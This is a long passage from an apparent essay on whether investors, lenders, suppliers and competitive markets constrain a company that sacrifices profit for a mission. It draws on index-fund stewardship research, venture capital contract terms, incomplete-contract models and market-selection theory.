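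Bebchuk and Hirst's *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) argues that index fund managers spend too little on overseeing companies. Competition doesn't correct this, because if BlackRock pays to improve a company, Vanguard's investors gain just as much without paying. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that BlackRock devotes fewer than four working days and $5,000 a year to a company for every $1 billion it has invested there, and that Vanguard and State Street devote about half as much.

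Bebchuk and Hirst also think index fund managers defer too much to executives. A fund manager may want a company's business, which confronting its executives could put at risk. Anyone who holds 5% or more of a company's shares and tries to influence it can also face costly legal obligations, and using so much power openly makes regulation more likely. These last two worries are realistic, since BlackRock and Vanguard halted meetings with companies in February 2025 after the SEC cracked down on ESG, according to a Financial Times report that Roe cites.

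Executives of the Big Three and several law professors dispute this account, arguing that good oversight attracts investors and that the firms' size and breadth give them reason to act. Scale helps when one policy applies to every company. If a manager held 8% of companies worth $50 trillion, and a common voting policy raised their value by 1%, the manager would earn an extra $16 million a year in fees. That could pay for a team to write voting guidelines, but not for a close study of each company's budget. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that a sense of duty and a wish to look responsible may also lead managers to do more than their fees justify.

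Voting costs little, so an index fund manager could still support an activist who has paid for the research, but in 2025 the largest managers rarely did. Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the candidates activists nominated, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%, according to figures Goswami reports from the data company Diligent. Only one campaign won the support of all three. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found that the Big Three backed 98.7% of management's own proposals in 2025. Most of those were routine director elections, and boards often settle with the strongest activists before a vote, so the figures exaggerate how deferential the firms are. Even so, the example company's managers have little reason to expect index funds to lead a campaign against the mission, and an activist could not count on the funds' votes.

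### Do companies with more index-fund owners behave differently?

Fund managers may also influence companies without a public fight. Appel, Gormley and Keim (2016), in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners*, looked for such influence at the boundary between two stock indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest American companies and the Russell 2000 the next 2,000. Each index gives larger companies more weight, so the 1,000th company, among the smallest in the Russell 1000, gets very little of the money invested in that index. The 1,001st is among the largest in the Russell 2000 and gets far more. The two companies are almost the same size, but index funds owned about 66% more of companies just below the boundary than of those just above it.

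Appel and colleagues found that companies with more index-fund ownership had more independent directors and were less likely to have shares with unequal votes. These companies were also more likely to remove a poison pill, which is a defense against takeovers. A one-standard-deviation increase in index-fund ownership raised the yearly chance of removal by 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 4%. Management's proposals got less support, and profitability improved over the longer term, but there was little effect on investment or executives' pay. Index funds seem to have affected shareholders' ability to replace managers more than how managers spent money. That could still endanger a company's mission by making the company easier to take over.

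*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, a later paper by Appel, Gormley and Keim, found that activist investors were more likely to seek board seats, and more likely to win them or obtain a sale of the company, when index funds owned more of its shares.

*Do Index Funds Monitor?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Heath and colleagues found that index funds were less likely than actively managed funds to vote against managers on contentious governance questions, and found no evidence that index funds influenced companies effectively in public or in private. Companies owned by index funds had boards that were less independent, and their executives' pay followed performance less closely.

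The studies disagree partly because they compare index funds with different shareholders. In Appel and colleagues' sample, actively managed funds owned about the same share of companies on either side of the boundary, so the extra index-fund shares must have come from other holders, perhaps including individuals who rarely vote. Heath and colleagues compared index funds with active funds, whose managers have more reason to study each company. Index funds could therefore oversee companies better than shareholders who rarely vote, but less well than active funds.

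That can't explain why one study found more independent boards and the other less independent ones, but the way researchers use the boundary may explain it. A company's rank within a Russell index depends partly on how many of its shares trade freely. If researchers choose companies by that rank, those at the bottom of the Russell 1000 may include many whose founders hold large blocks, and such companies tend to have different boards regardless of who else owns them. Appel and colleagues controlled for companies' size, and got similar results when they also controlled for freely traded shares. Their critics doubt that such controls are enough, and Heath and colleagues devised a different test. *Note on Russell-based Methodologies*, by one of Heath's co-authors, lists several papers in the dispute, including one in which Wei and Young examine whether the original effects were just selection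 bias.

Appel and colleagues' data come from before BlackRock bought Barclays' index business in 2009, when the Big Three held about half as much of the typical large company as in 2021. Neither study reliably shows how the firms behave now.

### Owning competitors

Index funds might even discourage a company from pursuing its own profit, because they also own its rivals. Suppose the example company cuts its prices and takes customers from a competitor. Its profit rises by $50 million a year, but the competitor's falls by $80 million. Someone who owns only the example company is better off, while a fund that owns 8% of both loses $2.4 million a year. Economists call such overlapping stakes common ownership, and some fear that it leads companies to compete less and charge more.

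Weaker competition would hold back one company's profit only to protect the whole industry's, so it would give company managers no general freedom to spend on a mission. Fund managers' fees are also too small to give them much reason to organise it. But competition could weaken without any plan if the largest shareholders never press company managers to win customers from rivals.

A group of states led by Texas made a stronger accusation in a lawsuit, alleging that the Big Three had bought shares in coal companies and used them to force down production, like a cartel. Vanguard settled in early 2026 for $29.5 million and agreed not to press companies to take any particular course to reduce their carbon emissions. The settlement does not establish that a cartel existed. Producing less coal reduces pollution and can also raise the price of coal, so pressure to cut production could be either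 climate policy or collusion.

### Protecting the rest of the market

In *Systematic Stewardship*, Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon argues that owning many companies protects an investor against the failure of one, but not against a financial crisis or climate damage that hurts them all. He therefore thinks funds that hold the whole market should try to reduce such risks, even at some cost to individual companies.

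Suppose the example company spends its $200 million a year on precautions against an accident that would harm other businesses, and these precautions add $2.5 billion to those businesses' value. A fund that owns 8% of every company loses $160 million on the example company and gains $200 million on the others. It should vote to keep the spending, although a shareholder who owned only the example company would want to end it. This is the best financial reason for an index fund to support a mission. But it applies only to harm that reduces other companies' profits, and the fund manager's share of the $40 million net gain is just $16,000 a year.

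### Why BlackRock stopped backing social proposals

For a few years, BlackRock seemed to act on this reasoning. From 2018 its chief executive, Larry Fink, urged companies to serve purposes beyond profit, and in 2020–21 BlackRock supported more than 45% of shareholders' environmental and social proposals. By 2023–24 it supported only 4%. Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, blames politics. Campaigners had turned to shareholders because Congress would not act, but Roe argues that Congress had often failed to act because powerful industries and many voters opposed the policies. Once shareholders began to succeed, the same opponents opposed them too.

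The oil industry and motorists had already defeated a carbon tax by the time BlackRock pressed companies about climate change. In response to that pressure, officials in oil-producing states and their allies threatened legal action, and from 2022 several states withdrew money from BlackRock's funds. In 2023 Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, wrote that asset managers should not be "the environmental police".

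BlackRock's support for shareholder proposals grew under a Republican president and collapsed under a Democratic one, so a change of president does not explain the retreat. Worse proposals don't seem to explain all of it either, because shareholders' overall support only halved while BlackRock's fell by about 90%. Roe explains convincingly why BlackRock retreated, but he doesn't show that it was ever willing to sacrifice returns. He suggests that the firm also wanted to attract European clients and younger savers, and losing state pension money was a business problem as well as a political one.

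Other investors have also become less supportive of environmental and social proposals. At large and medium-sized companies, average support fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, according to Stewart. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) reports 11.8% support across American companies in 2026. A third of the 2026 proposals came from opponents of ESG and got almost no votes. Without them, support rose slightly to 18.0%, but fewer than 100 proposals remained. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

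### New rules on proposals and votes

Part of the decline in shareholder proposals followed two changes in SEC policy. In February 2025 the SEC let companies leave more proposals off the ballot, and that November it stopped giving its opinion on which ones they could exclude. Shareholders voted on 331 governance and sustainability proposals in the 2026 season, about half as many as two years earlier.

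The government also challenged proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, whose recommendations some funds follow almost automatically. In December 2025 the White House issued an order meant to curb their influence, and J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo reduced their reliance on the advisers. An activist may now have to persuade more investors one by one.

The Big Three have begun to let clients choose how to vote. Institutions with about a quarter of the eligible money joined BlackRock's programme. Vanguard invited more than a million individual investors to join a trial. About 40,000 had joined by the end of 2024, and most chose options that favoured management. In 2025, ExxonMobil introduced a programme that lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board.

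Some reformers would take voting decisions away from index fund managers. In *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Jonathan Macey proposes that index funds copy the other shareholders' votes. If those shareholders split 60 to 40, each fund would split its votes the same way. At the example company, an activist needs 69% of the other votes to defeat a board that all the index funds support. Under Macey's proposal, the activist would need only half.

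Hu and colleagues tested this rule on nearly 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025 and found that the rule would have changed only 12 results. None was a director election or a proxy contest, which is surprising given how much credit index funds received for Engine No. 1's win at ExxonMobil. The test suggests index funds rarely decide a vote alone. It can't measure their influence on managers who change course to avoid losing a vote, or on activists who never start a campaign because they expect the funds to oppose them.

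### Shares that funds have to buy

Index rules also affect companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A newly listed company used to wait at least three months to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). Under rules that took effect on 1 May 2026, it can normally join after 15 trading days if its total value would rank it among the 40 largest members. Nasdaq checks the company's rank at the end of the seventh trading day and need not remove another company to make room, according to its *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026).

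Nasdaq (2026) also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares trade freely. It now limits the weight of a company whose freely traded portion is below a certain level to three times that portion. If a company worth $1 trillion lists all its shares but only 5% trade freely, Nasdaq counts it as worth $150 billion. Funds that own 2% of the value Nasdaq counts for each company would have to buy $3 billion of this company's shares, or 6% of those available. Some individual investors objected that this could steer savings into unproven or overvalued companies before their prices had settled. Most of the professional investors who responded supported faster entry.

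The law firm Ashurst (2026) named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of listings the change could affect. A fund that tracks the index has to buy such a company's shares even if its founders keep most of the votes or its directors put a mission ahead of profit. Other investors can still demand a lower price because of those arrangements, but index funds will buy without demanding one.

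## How does the need for new money give investors control?

Companies usually raise their first outside money years before an index fund can buy their shares. Investors study the business before providing that money, and they can refuse to invest. A listed company that sells new shares or borrows faces similar scrutiny.

Frank Easterbrook, an American legal scholar, argued in 1984 that this scrutiny helps to explain why companies pay dividends. A company that pays out most of its profit must raise money from banks and share buyers whenever it wants to expand, and each time they examine its managers and plans before setting a price for their money. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers of companies that keep their profit avoid this inspection and the risk that nobody will fund a project or that the money will be expensive.

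The example company pays all its profit to shareholders, so it has to sell shares to raise $2 billion for new factories. At $100 a share, it sells 20 million shares, or 16.7% of the enlarged company. If the mission spending lowers the price to $80, it has to sell 25 million, or 20%. The difference can decide who runs the company. A founder who owned 61 million of the original 100 million shares would have 50.8% of the votes after a sale at $100, but only 48.8% after a sale at $80.

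The managers could also stop paying dividends. By saving the $800 million a year left after the mission spending, they would have the $2 billion in two and a half years without needing any new investor's approval.

Jensen's main evidence of what managers do with such freedom comes from the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s and left American oil companies with far more cash than they had good projects to spend it on. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although it earned less than investors could have earned elsewhere, and they bought unrelated businesses, including a chain of shops and a maker of office equipment. Oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced investment plans. Spare cash can let managers pursue a public purpose, but these managers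 used it to expand their companies instead.

Many large companies pay out much of their cash to shareholders. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* calculates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash instead of $160 billion. But established companies seldom have to raise new money from investors. *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995) cites the view that the stock market allocates little of the economy's capital, which leaves managers who pay low dividends with few outsiders to convince. The need for new money therefore puts little pressure on most mature, profitable companies.

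### Do investors charge less when they like the mission?

Some investors may accept a lower return for the sake of a company's mission, so a mission doesn't necessarily make it more expensive to raise money. The example company's $800 million a year is worth $8 billion to investors who want a 10% return, but $10 billion ($800 million ÷ 0.08) to investors who accept 8%. The higher valuation would put the share price back at $100.

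Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, found that some investors accept lower returns to support social or environmental aims. They studied about 24,000 investments in 4,659 venture capital and growth funds between 1995 and 2014. The 159 impact funds, which openly pursue such aims alongside a financial one, returned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable funds.

Low returns could have been bad luck, so Barber and colleagues also estimated the return investors could have expected from each fund, using information available when they committed their money. They then measured how much a higher expected return and an impact aim each raised the chance that an investor would choose a fund. Comparing the two effects, they concluded that investors knowingly gave up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of expected return a year.

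Development organisations, foundations, banks, insurers and public pension funds were among the most willing. Some probably wanted to please regulators or local politicians as much as to do good. Investors subject to laws against investing for non-financial reasons, such as the American law on private pension plans, were less willing. Venture funds aim for much higher returns than 10%, so we can't simply take three points off the example company's discount rate. Only about 3% of the funds in the sample were impact funds, so a company that needs a lot of money will soon have to approach other investors.

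On the stock market, those other investors largely set the price. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) examined what happens when investors sell the shares of companies they consider harmful. The buyers want a discount, but only a tiny one, because the shares of shunned companies rise and fall much like other companies' shares. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and that their selling raises a shunned company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. If the example company had no mission and had to offer investors 10.0044% instead of 10%, its share price would fall from $100 to $99.96.

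The effect stays small even with a trade group's much higher estimate of how much money follows environmental and social criteria. Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports that the effect rises to 8 basis points under that estimate. That would take the share price to about $99.21. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to make a real difference.

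Some evidence, however, suggests that a mission can lower a company's cost of capital. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a study in which companies with environmental and social ratings one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. If the example company's mission cut its cost of capital by that much, its shares would trade at about $95, and most of the $20 loss would disappear. But badly rated companies may be riskier in other ways, and a company can get a good rating without giving up any profit. Berk and van Binsbergen tested the effect more directly by looking at companies that entered or left a well-known social index because their ratings had changed, and found little effect on share prices.

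Investors who want to support a mission can do more by providing new money on terms that others would refuse. If a foundation pays $100 each for the example company's 20 million new shares while the mission continues, the company has a business worth $8 billion and another $2 billion in cash, so each of its 120 million shares is worth $83.33. The foundation has paid $2 billion for shares worth $1.67 billion, in effect giving away $333 million, and the founder keeps a majority with 61 million shares. It is unclear how often investors accept such terms. According to *Impact Investing and Venture Capital Industry*, claims of cheaper venture capital for start-ups with a social aim often rest on anecdotes.

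### Why a founder without money has to give up control

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) worked out when an investor will insist on control. Their model has a founder with an idea but no money, and an investor who cares only about financial returns. The two can't foresee every future decision, so they can't write a contract that covers them all and can only agree on who will decide.

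Suppose a project costs 80 and, once it is running, whoever controls it chooses between two paths. The profit path returns 100 in money. The mission path returns 60 in money and gives the founder satisfaction worth 50, which nobody else can enjoy or sell. The mission path is worth more in total, 110 against 100, but the 60 it returns in money cannot repay the investor's 80.

An investor who puts up the 80 and leaves the founder in charge will therefore lose money. Giving the founder a financial stake doesn't help. As Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, sets out the problem, a founder who receives a share θ of the money *V* and a private benefit *B* will choose whatever makes

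*B* + θ*V*

as large as possible. With a 20% share, the founder gets 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 from the mission path and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from the profit path. The founder would prefer profit only if θ were above 1.25, meaning that they received more than all the money there was. No pay package can do that, so the investor has to take control instead. The investor then chooses the profit path and gets 80, and the founder gets 20.

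The founder would gladly pay the investor to choose the mission path. But that path returns only 60 in money, so even if the founder handed over all of it, the investor would be 20 short, and the founder can't repay the investor with satisfaction. A founder who could contribute 20 at the start would need only 60 from the investor. The investor could then break even by taking all the money from the mission path, and the founder could safely keep control, gaining 50 for an outlay of 20. A donor who supplied the missing 20 would have the same effect.

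The founder and investor can also agree to let control depend on whether times are good or bad. Suppose the two are equally likely. In good times the mission path returns 90 in money and the profit path 120. In bad times they return 30 and 80. The averages are still 60 and 100. If the founder has control in good times and the investor in bad times, the project returns 90 or 80, an average of 85. That is enough to repay the investor, and the founder gets to pursue the mission half the time. No value is lost, because in bad times the two paths have the same total value of 80. Aghion and Bolton's general case for such arrangements is more complicated than this example, and *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a later comment on their paper, shows that it needs an extra condition.

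The model treats all private benefits alike. Hart's examples include pride in a successful project and the power to give jobs to incompetent relatives, and an investor would stop either if it cost money. The model also leaves out the people a mission is supposed to help. If they gained 1,000 from the mission path, the investor would still choose the profit path unless somebody paid the difference.

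### Why investors pay in stages

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, usually pay for a year or two of work and then decide whether to pay for more. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) treats each round of financing as an option, since the investors can either continue or stop.

The option to stop funding is valuable. Consider a start-up that needs $10 million now and $40 million next year, and has a one-in-four chance of becoming worth $160 million. Its average value is $40 million, so an investor who committed the whole $50 million at the start would lose $10 million on average. Now suppose the first year's work will reveal whether the idea is hopeless, which is true half the time. The investor pays $10 million and stops if the idea is hopeless. If it isn't, the chance of success is now one in two, so the investor pays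 another $40 million for something worth $80 million on average. The investor makes that $40 million gain half the time, so the average gain is $20 million, or $10 million after subtracting the initial investment.

Staging therefore helps some companies get funding they otherwise wouldn't. But the founder also has to satisfy investors again before the cash runs out. If the company spends money and time on a mission in its first year, it has less to show investors at the end of that year.

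Investors check more often when a company is hard to judge from outside. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that monitoring was more frequent in industries with fewer physical assets and more research. If a company fails, its half-finished research may be worth nothing, whereas a factory keeps some resale value.

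A refusal of funding can close a company even if its business is sound. Parry, who built an economic model of how start-ups find investors, estimates that about 40% of American start-ups backed by venture capital close too early, and that half of these would have been sold or listed on a stock market if their funding had continued. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe what a closed company would have achieved. If it is roughly right, founders have good reason to fear a refusal whatever they think of their company's prospects.

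### What investors write into the contract

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) gives the most detailed picture of the terms in venture capital contracts. Fourteen venture capital firms provided the contracts for 213 investments in 119 American companies, most of them made in the late 1990s. The sample probably overrepresents the better firms, and terms have changed since, but the basic clauses are still in use.

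For example, the founders of a small start-up might hold 30 million shares when a fund pays $10 million for 10 million new ones. At $1 a share, the company is now worth $40 million, and the fund owns 25% of it.

The fund normally wants a liquidation preference, which entitles it to get its money back from a sale before the founders receive anything. If someone buys the company for $20 million, a fund with ordinary shares would get $5 million. With a preference, it gets its $10 million back. If its shares are also "participating", it takes the $10 million and then a quarter of what remains, for a total of $12.5 million, and the founders get $7.5 million. In more than 98% of the 213 financings Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors had a claim at least as large as their original investment, and in 82 they held participating shares. A preference makes a modest sale much more attractive to the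 fund than to the founders, who may want to keep going in the hope of something better.

Anti-dilution terms protect the fund if the company later sells shares more cheaply, which investors call a down round. Suppose the start-up does badly and has to raise its next $10 million at 50 cents a share. It issues 20 million shares, twice as many as it would have at the old price, and the founders' stake falls from 75% to 50%. Under a full ratchet, the first fund's purchase price also drops to 50 cents, so its 10 million shares become 20 million and the founders are left with 42.9%. A weighted-average clause is gentler. It sets the fund's new price at

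$1 × (40 million + 10 million) ÷ (40 million + 20 million) = $0.83

where 40 million is the number of shares before the round, 10 million is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and 20 million is the number it actually bought. The fund ends up with 12 million shares and the founders with 48.4%. Nearly 95% of the contracts had some protection of this kind, and about a fifth of those used a full ratchet.

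Either clause leaves these founders with less than half the votes, so the other shareholders together can outvote them. This happens when the company is short of cash and least able to bargain. The student lender MPower was also short of cash when it accepted a down round.

Investors also bargain for direct power over decisions. Protective provisions let them veto certain actions, commonly a sale of the company, a new issue of shares or a change to its founding document. A veto can only block an action, but if the company will run out of cash in three months, an investor who can block the next share issue can demand major concessions in return for allowing it.

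Board seats give investors a say in hiring and firing the chief executive. The typical board in the sample had six members. Investors controlled a majority of seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and outsiders approved by both sides held the deciding votes. Investors had more power as shareholders. They held most of the shareholder votes after 53% of the financings, even if managers met every target in the contract.

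A fund must eventually return money to its own investors, so it also needs a way to turn its shares into cash. In 79% of the financings, the fund could require the company to buy back the fund's shares, typically after five years. Few young companies can afford this. In about a third of these contracts, failure to pay gave the fund control of the board, the right to sell the company, or both. Some contracts let investors force a sale if the company had not listed on a stock exchange within five years.

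### How control moves with performance

About 73% of the contracts made some right or payment depend on later events. In one, investors gained voting control if profit fell below a set figure. In another, they gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low. Other investors held back money until the company had finished a clinical trial, obtained a patent or hired a new chief executive. Investors can also make funding conditional on a change in the company's legal structure, as OpenAI's investors later did.

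One founder could veto any sale of the company for three years, as long as revenue and profit reached at least 80% of the business plan's targets. At a company that had planned to earn $1 billion and then spent $200 million of it on a mission, the founder would only just keep this veto.

Kaplan and Stromberg found that, across these clauses, investors take full control when a company does badly, and founders keep or regain control as it improves. If the company does very well, investors keep their share of the profits but give up most of their special powers. In 95% of the financings, investors' shares turned into ordinary ones when the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid. By then the company has public shareholders, and activist funds can buy its shares.

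This is close to what Aghion and Bolton's model recommends, but Hart points out that the model alone doesn't explain why investors take over in bad times and not good ones, since a founder may also be the wrong person to run a company that has suddenly become huge. Hart suggests that founders would have little reason to work for success if it meant losing their job.

The study's published figures suggest that investors have more control in later rounds. Investors had a board majority after 12% of first rounds but 25% of all rounds, and a voting majority after 41% of first rounds but 53% of all rounds. Hart reported less investor control in late rounds, based on an earlier version of the study. Founders usually give up a little control in each round. Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) also found that investors got more control rights in riskier ventures.

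### Replacing the founder

Investors with enough votes can replace a founder who won't change course. In *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (2002), Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri compared Silicon Valley start-ups and found that those with venture capital were more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. The founder agreed to some of these changes, while others looked hostile.

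Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their company was three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing. Four out of five founders who gave up the job did so under pressure.

These figures show that investors remove founders, but not that they do it to end a mission. A person who is good at inventing a product may be bad at managing 500 people, and investors would then want a change even if the founder cared only about money. Still, a new chief executive is less likely to share the founder's attachment to the mission and, like any newcomer paid in shares, will gain from ending it.

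### When investors compete for the company

Founders get much better terms when several investors want the same company. If investors valued the example company at $50 billion before the new money arrived, it would give up less than 4% of its shares to raise $2 billion, and an investor who demanded a board seat would probably lose the deal to one who didn't. Founders of American start-ups have become better at keeping control of their boards after early rounds. One reason is the growth of late-stage money, much of it from mutual funds, hedge funds and other newcomers. Investment in start-ups at their third main round or later rose from $14.2 billion in 2002 to $80 billion in 2019.

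Gunderson Dettmer's *2025 Venture Capital Report*, based on thousands of deals the law firm handled, shows how unevenly investors now spread their money. Ten companies received more than half of all the venture capital invested in 2025. Among companies raising a fourth round or later, the median AI company had a valuation 5.3 times that of the median company in other fields, or 3.7 times when the most expensive tenth of deals is excluded. The firm found that investors in these late rounds were very selective about companies but less concerned about price than investors in earlier rounds. Down rounds were most common in the third round, where several AI companies went through one.

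These figures cover prices, not how many vetoes or board seats investors got. A high valuation lets a founder keep more of the votes because the company sells fewer shares, but an investor can pay a high price and still ask for a veto. Gunderson Dettmer also warns against reading record valuations for very young companies as a sign of founders' bargaining power, since many founders now achieve more before they seek funding.

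Nearly 40% of the late rounds included purchases of shares from founders or employees. A founder who sells this way loses some votes but gains money of their own to put toward a mission. The founder in Aghion and Bolton's model had no such money.

Competition among investors isn't enough to fund an unprofitable mission. In the model, it lets the founder keep the 20 left over from the profit path, but no investor who cares only about money will pay 80 for a project that returns 60, however many are bidding. But if investors come to believe that the mission path will return 90, they can expect a profit without taking control, and the founder can have both the money and the mission. If they later change their minds and the company still needs cash, the founder has to bargain again from a weaker position.

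### Lenders and suppliers

A lender has no vote at shareholders' meetings and gets its power from the loan contract. *When Should Control Be Shared?* gives the example of loans that forbid managers to sell assets or raise the dividend without the lender's approval. Hart notes that if a company misses a payment, creditors can seize its assets or push it into bankruptcy, where they often gain some of an owner's powers.

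Jensen thought debt disciplined managers better than dividends did, because a board can cut a dividend but has to pay interest. Suppose the example company owed $600 million a year in interest. In a normal year, with a profit of $1 billion before interest and mission spending, it could pay the interest, spend $200 million on its mission and have $200 million left. If that profit fell to $750 million, it would not cover both, and only the lenders could sue if they weren't paid. Investors seem to welcome this restriction. According to studies Jensen cites, share prices rose by about 22% over two days when companies replaced shares with debt, and fell by about 10% when they replaced debt with shares. Tax savings explain some of this, but Jensen thought they did not explain all of it.

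He expected debt to matter less for fast-growing companies with no spare cash, because they have to ask investors for money regularly anyway. Many such companies also have no steady profit to pay interest from. They often turn instead to their suppliers, who may deliver now and accept payment later, lend the money for a purchase, or buy shares. Gunderson Dettmer reports that strategic investors, companies with a business interest in the start-ups they back, take part more in late rounds for AI companies than in other deals. Amazon and Google, for instance, both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

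A supplier that invests in a company can be more patient with its mission than an investor who has only the shares, such as a venture capital fund, because the supplier also profits from what the company buys. Suppose a maker of industrial machinery pays $100 a share for the example company's 20 million new shares, and the company spends the whole $2 billion on the supplier's machines. With the mission spending in place, the shares are worth $333 million less than the supplier paid. But if half the price of each machine is profit, the supplier earns $1 billion on the sale, which more than covers that loss.

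A supplier's tolerance for a company's mission depends on whether the company keeps buying. The supplier has little reason to object if the mission costs shareholders $200 million a year and leaves orders unchanged, but good reason to object if it slows the company's growth, even if shareholders are happy with it. Even without a board seat, the supplier could, depending on the contract, raise prices, serve other customers first, demand earlier payment or decline to renew. A company that can't quickly find another supplier has to take those possibilities seriously, even if its founder holds most of the votes.

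## Do competitive markets eliminate firms that do not maximise profit?

A company that needs nothing from investors or suppliers still needs customers, and it may lose them to rivals that don't sacrifice profit for a mission. Economists use the term market selection for the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximise profit, whatever their managers intend. If the claim is right, mission spending can't last in a competitive industry, even where the law, the shareholders and the board all allow it.

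### Alchian's survivors and Friedman's

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, questioned whether managers can maximise profit at all. A manager who chooses between a safe project and a risky one with a higher average profit doesn't know what either will earn, so neither is simply the most profitable choice. But Alchian argued that competitive markets still eliminate firms that lose money and keep those that make it, whatever reasoning led to their results.

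Alchian compares firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually the only travellers still moving are on that road. An onlooker might praise their foresight, although they were just lucky. Even a company that has traded for a century may have survived by luck. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

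Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further and concluded that economists can assume firms maximise profit without asking what managers are thinking. Just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, successful firms in his view behave as if they had calculated how to maximise profit. A firm that behaves otherwise tends to lose resources and can carry on only if outsiders keep supplying more.

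These two positions leave different amounts of room for mission spending. Alchian argues that a firm needs only a positive profit, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf." Friedman argues that firms that last will earn close to the maximum profit. The example company still earns $800 million a year after its mission spending, but economists could count that as a loss. If its shareholders have $10 billion invested and could earn 10% elsewhere, the first $1 billion of profit only covers the cost of that capital, so the company falls $200 million short.

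In a perfectly competitive market, the best-run firms earn just enough to cover the cost of capital, so only a firm that maximises profit breaks even. Alchian thought this assumption very implausible and accused economists of using it to hide the difference between making a profit and maximising it. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defence of profit maximisation, while evolutionary economists credit it with reviving their own approach.

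### What selection needs, and how fast it works

Tjalling Koopmans objected in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957) that if economists believe firms maximise profit because of selection, they should study selection itself, since it may lead to profit maximisation only in certain circumstances. Sidney Winter began to work out those circumstances in the 1960s and developed this work with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

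One requirement for market selection is that firms behave consistently over time. If a company happens to maximise profit this year but does something quite different next year, this year's success does not spread the behaviour that caused it. The same applies to a mission that one chief executive adopts and the next one drops.

Profitable firms must also grow faster than others. Take two firms with $10 billion of capital each that reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10% a year, and the other earns 8% because of its mission. After *t* years, the slower firm's share of the market is

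1.08^*t* ÷ (1.08^*t* + 1.10^*t*)

if sales follow capital. Its share falls from half to 39% after 25 years and 14% after 100. The firm itself never shrinks, and after 25 years it has $68 billion of capital. Its founders would be long dead before competition made it a minor firm, and by then its industry might not exist.

Market selection can also have no effect on a firm that gives up profit for a mission. Suppose the more profitable firm pays half its $1 billion profit in dividends and reinvests the other $500 million. The firm with the mission earns $800 million, so it can also reinvest $500 million and pay its shareholders $300 million. Both firms then grow at 5% a year, and neither gains on the other. The shareholders pay for the mission through lower dividends, so they, or someone who buys their shares, have a reason to end it.

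Competition eliminates less profitable firms much faster if their rivals use their advantage to cut prices. If a price war reduces one firm's annual return from 10% to 1% and another's from 8% to -1%, the second firm has to borrow or sell assets.

Even then, conditions have to stay the same for long enough for the other firms to be eliminated. Nelson and Winter showed that profit maximisers eventually take over in a model where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. But *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* points out that successful firms change prices as they grow. If bakeries with gas ovens have the lowest costs, they will expand and buy more gas, which may make gas expensive enough for electric ovens to become cheaper to run. According to *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, very strong selection can also leave an economy with few of the firms it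 will need when conditions change, because those firms were doing badly under the old conditions.

### When giving up profit hurts a rival more

In some markets, a firm can outlast its rivals because it does not maximise profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they make. Each unit costs $10 to make. If each firm makes 30 units, the price is $40, so each earns $30 per unit, or $900 in total. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output.

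Now suppose one firm makes 45 units. The price falls to $25, so it earns 45 × $15, or $675, and its rival earns 30 × $15, or $450. The first firm has given up $225 in profit but has reduced its rival's profit by $450. If each firm also pays $500 a year in rent, the rival can't cover it and closes, even though it did nothing wrong.

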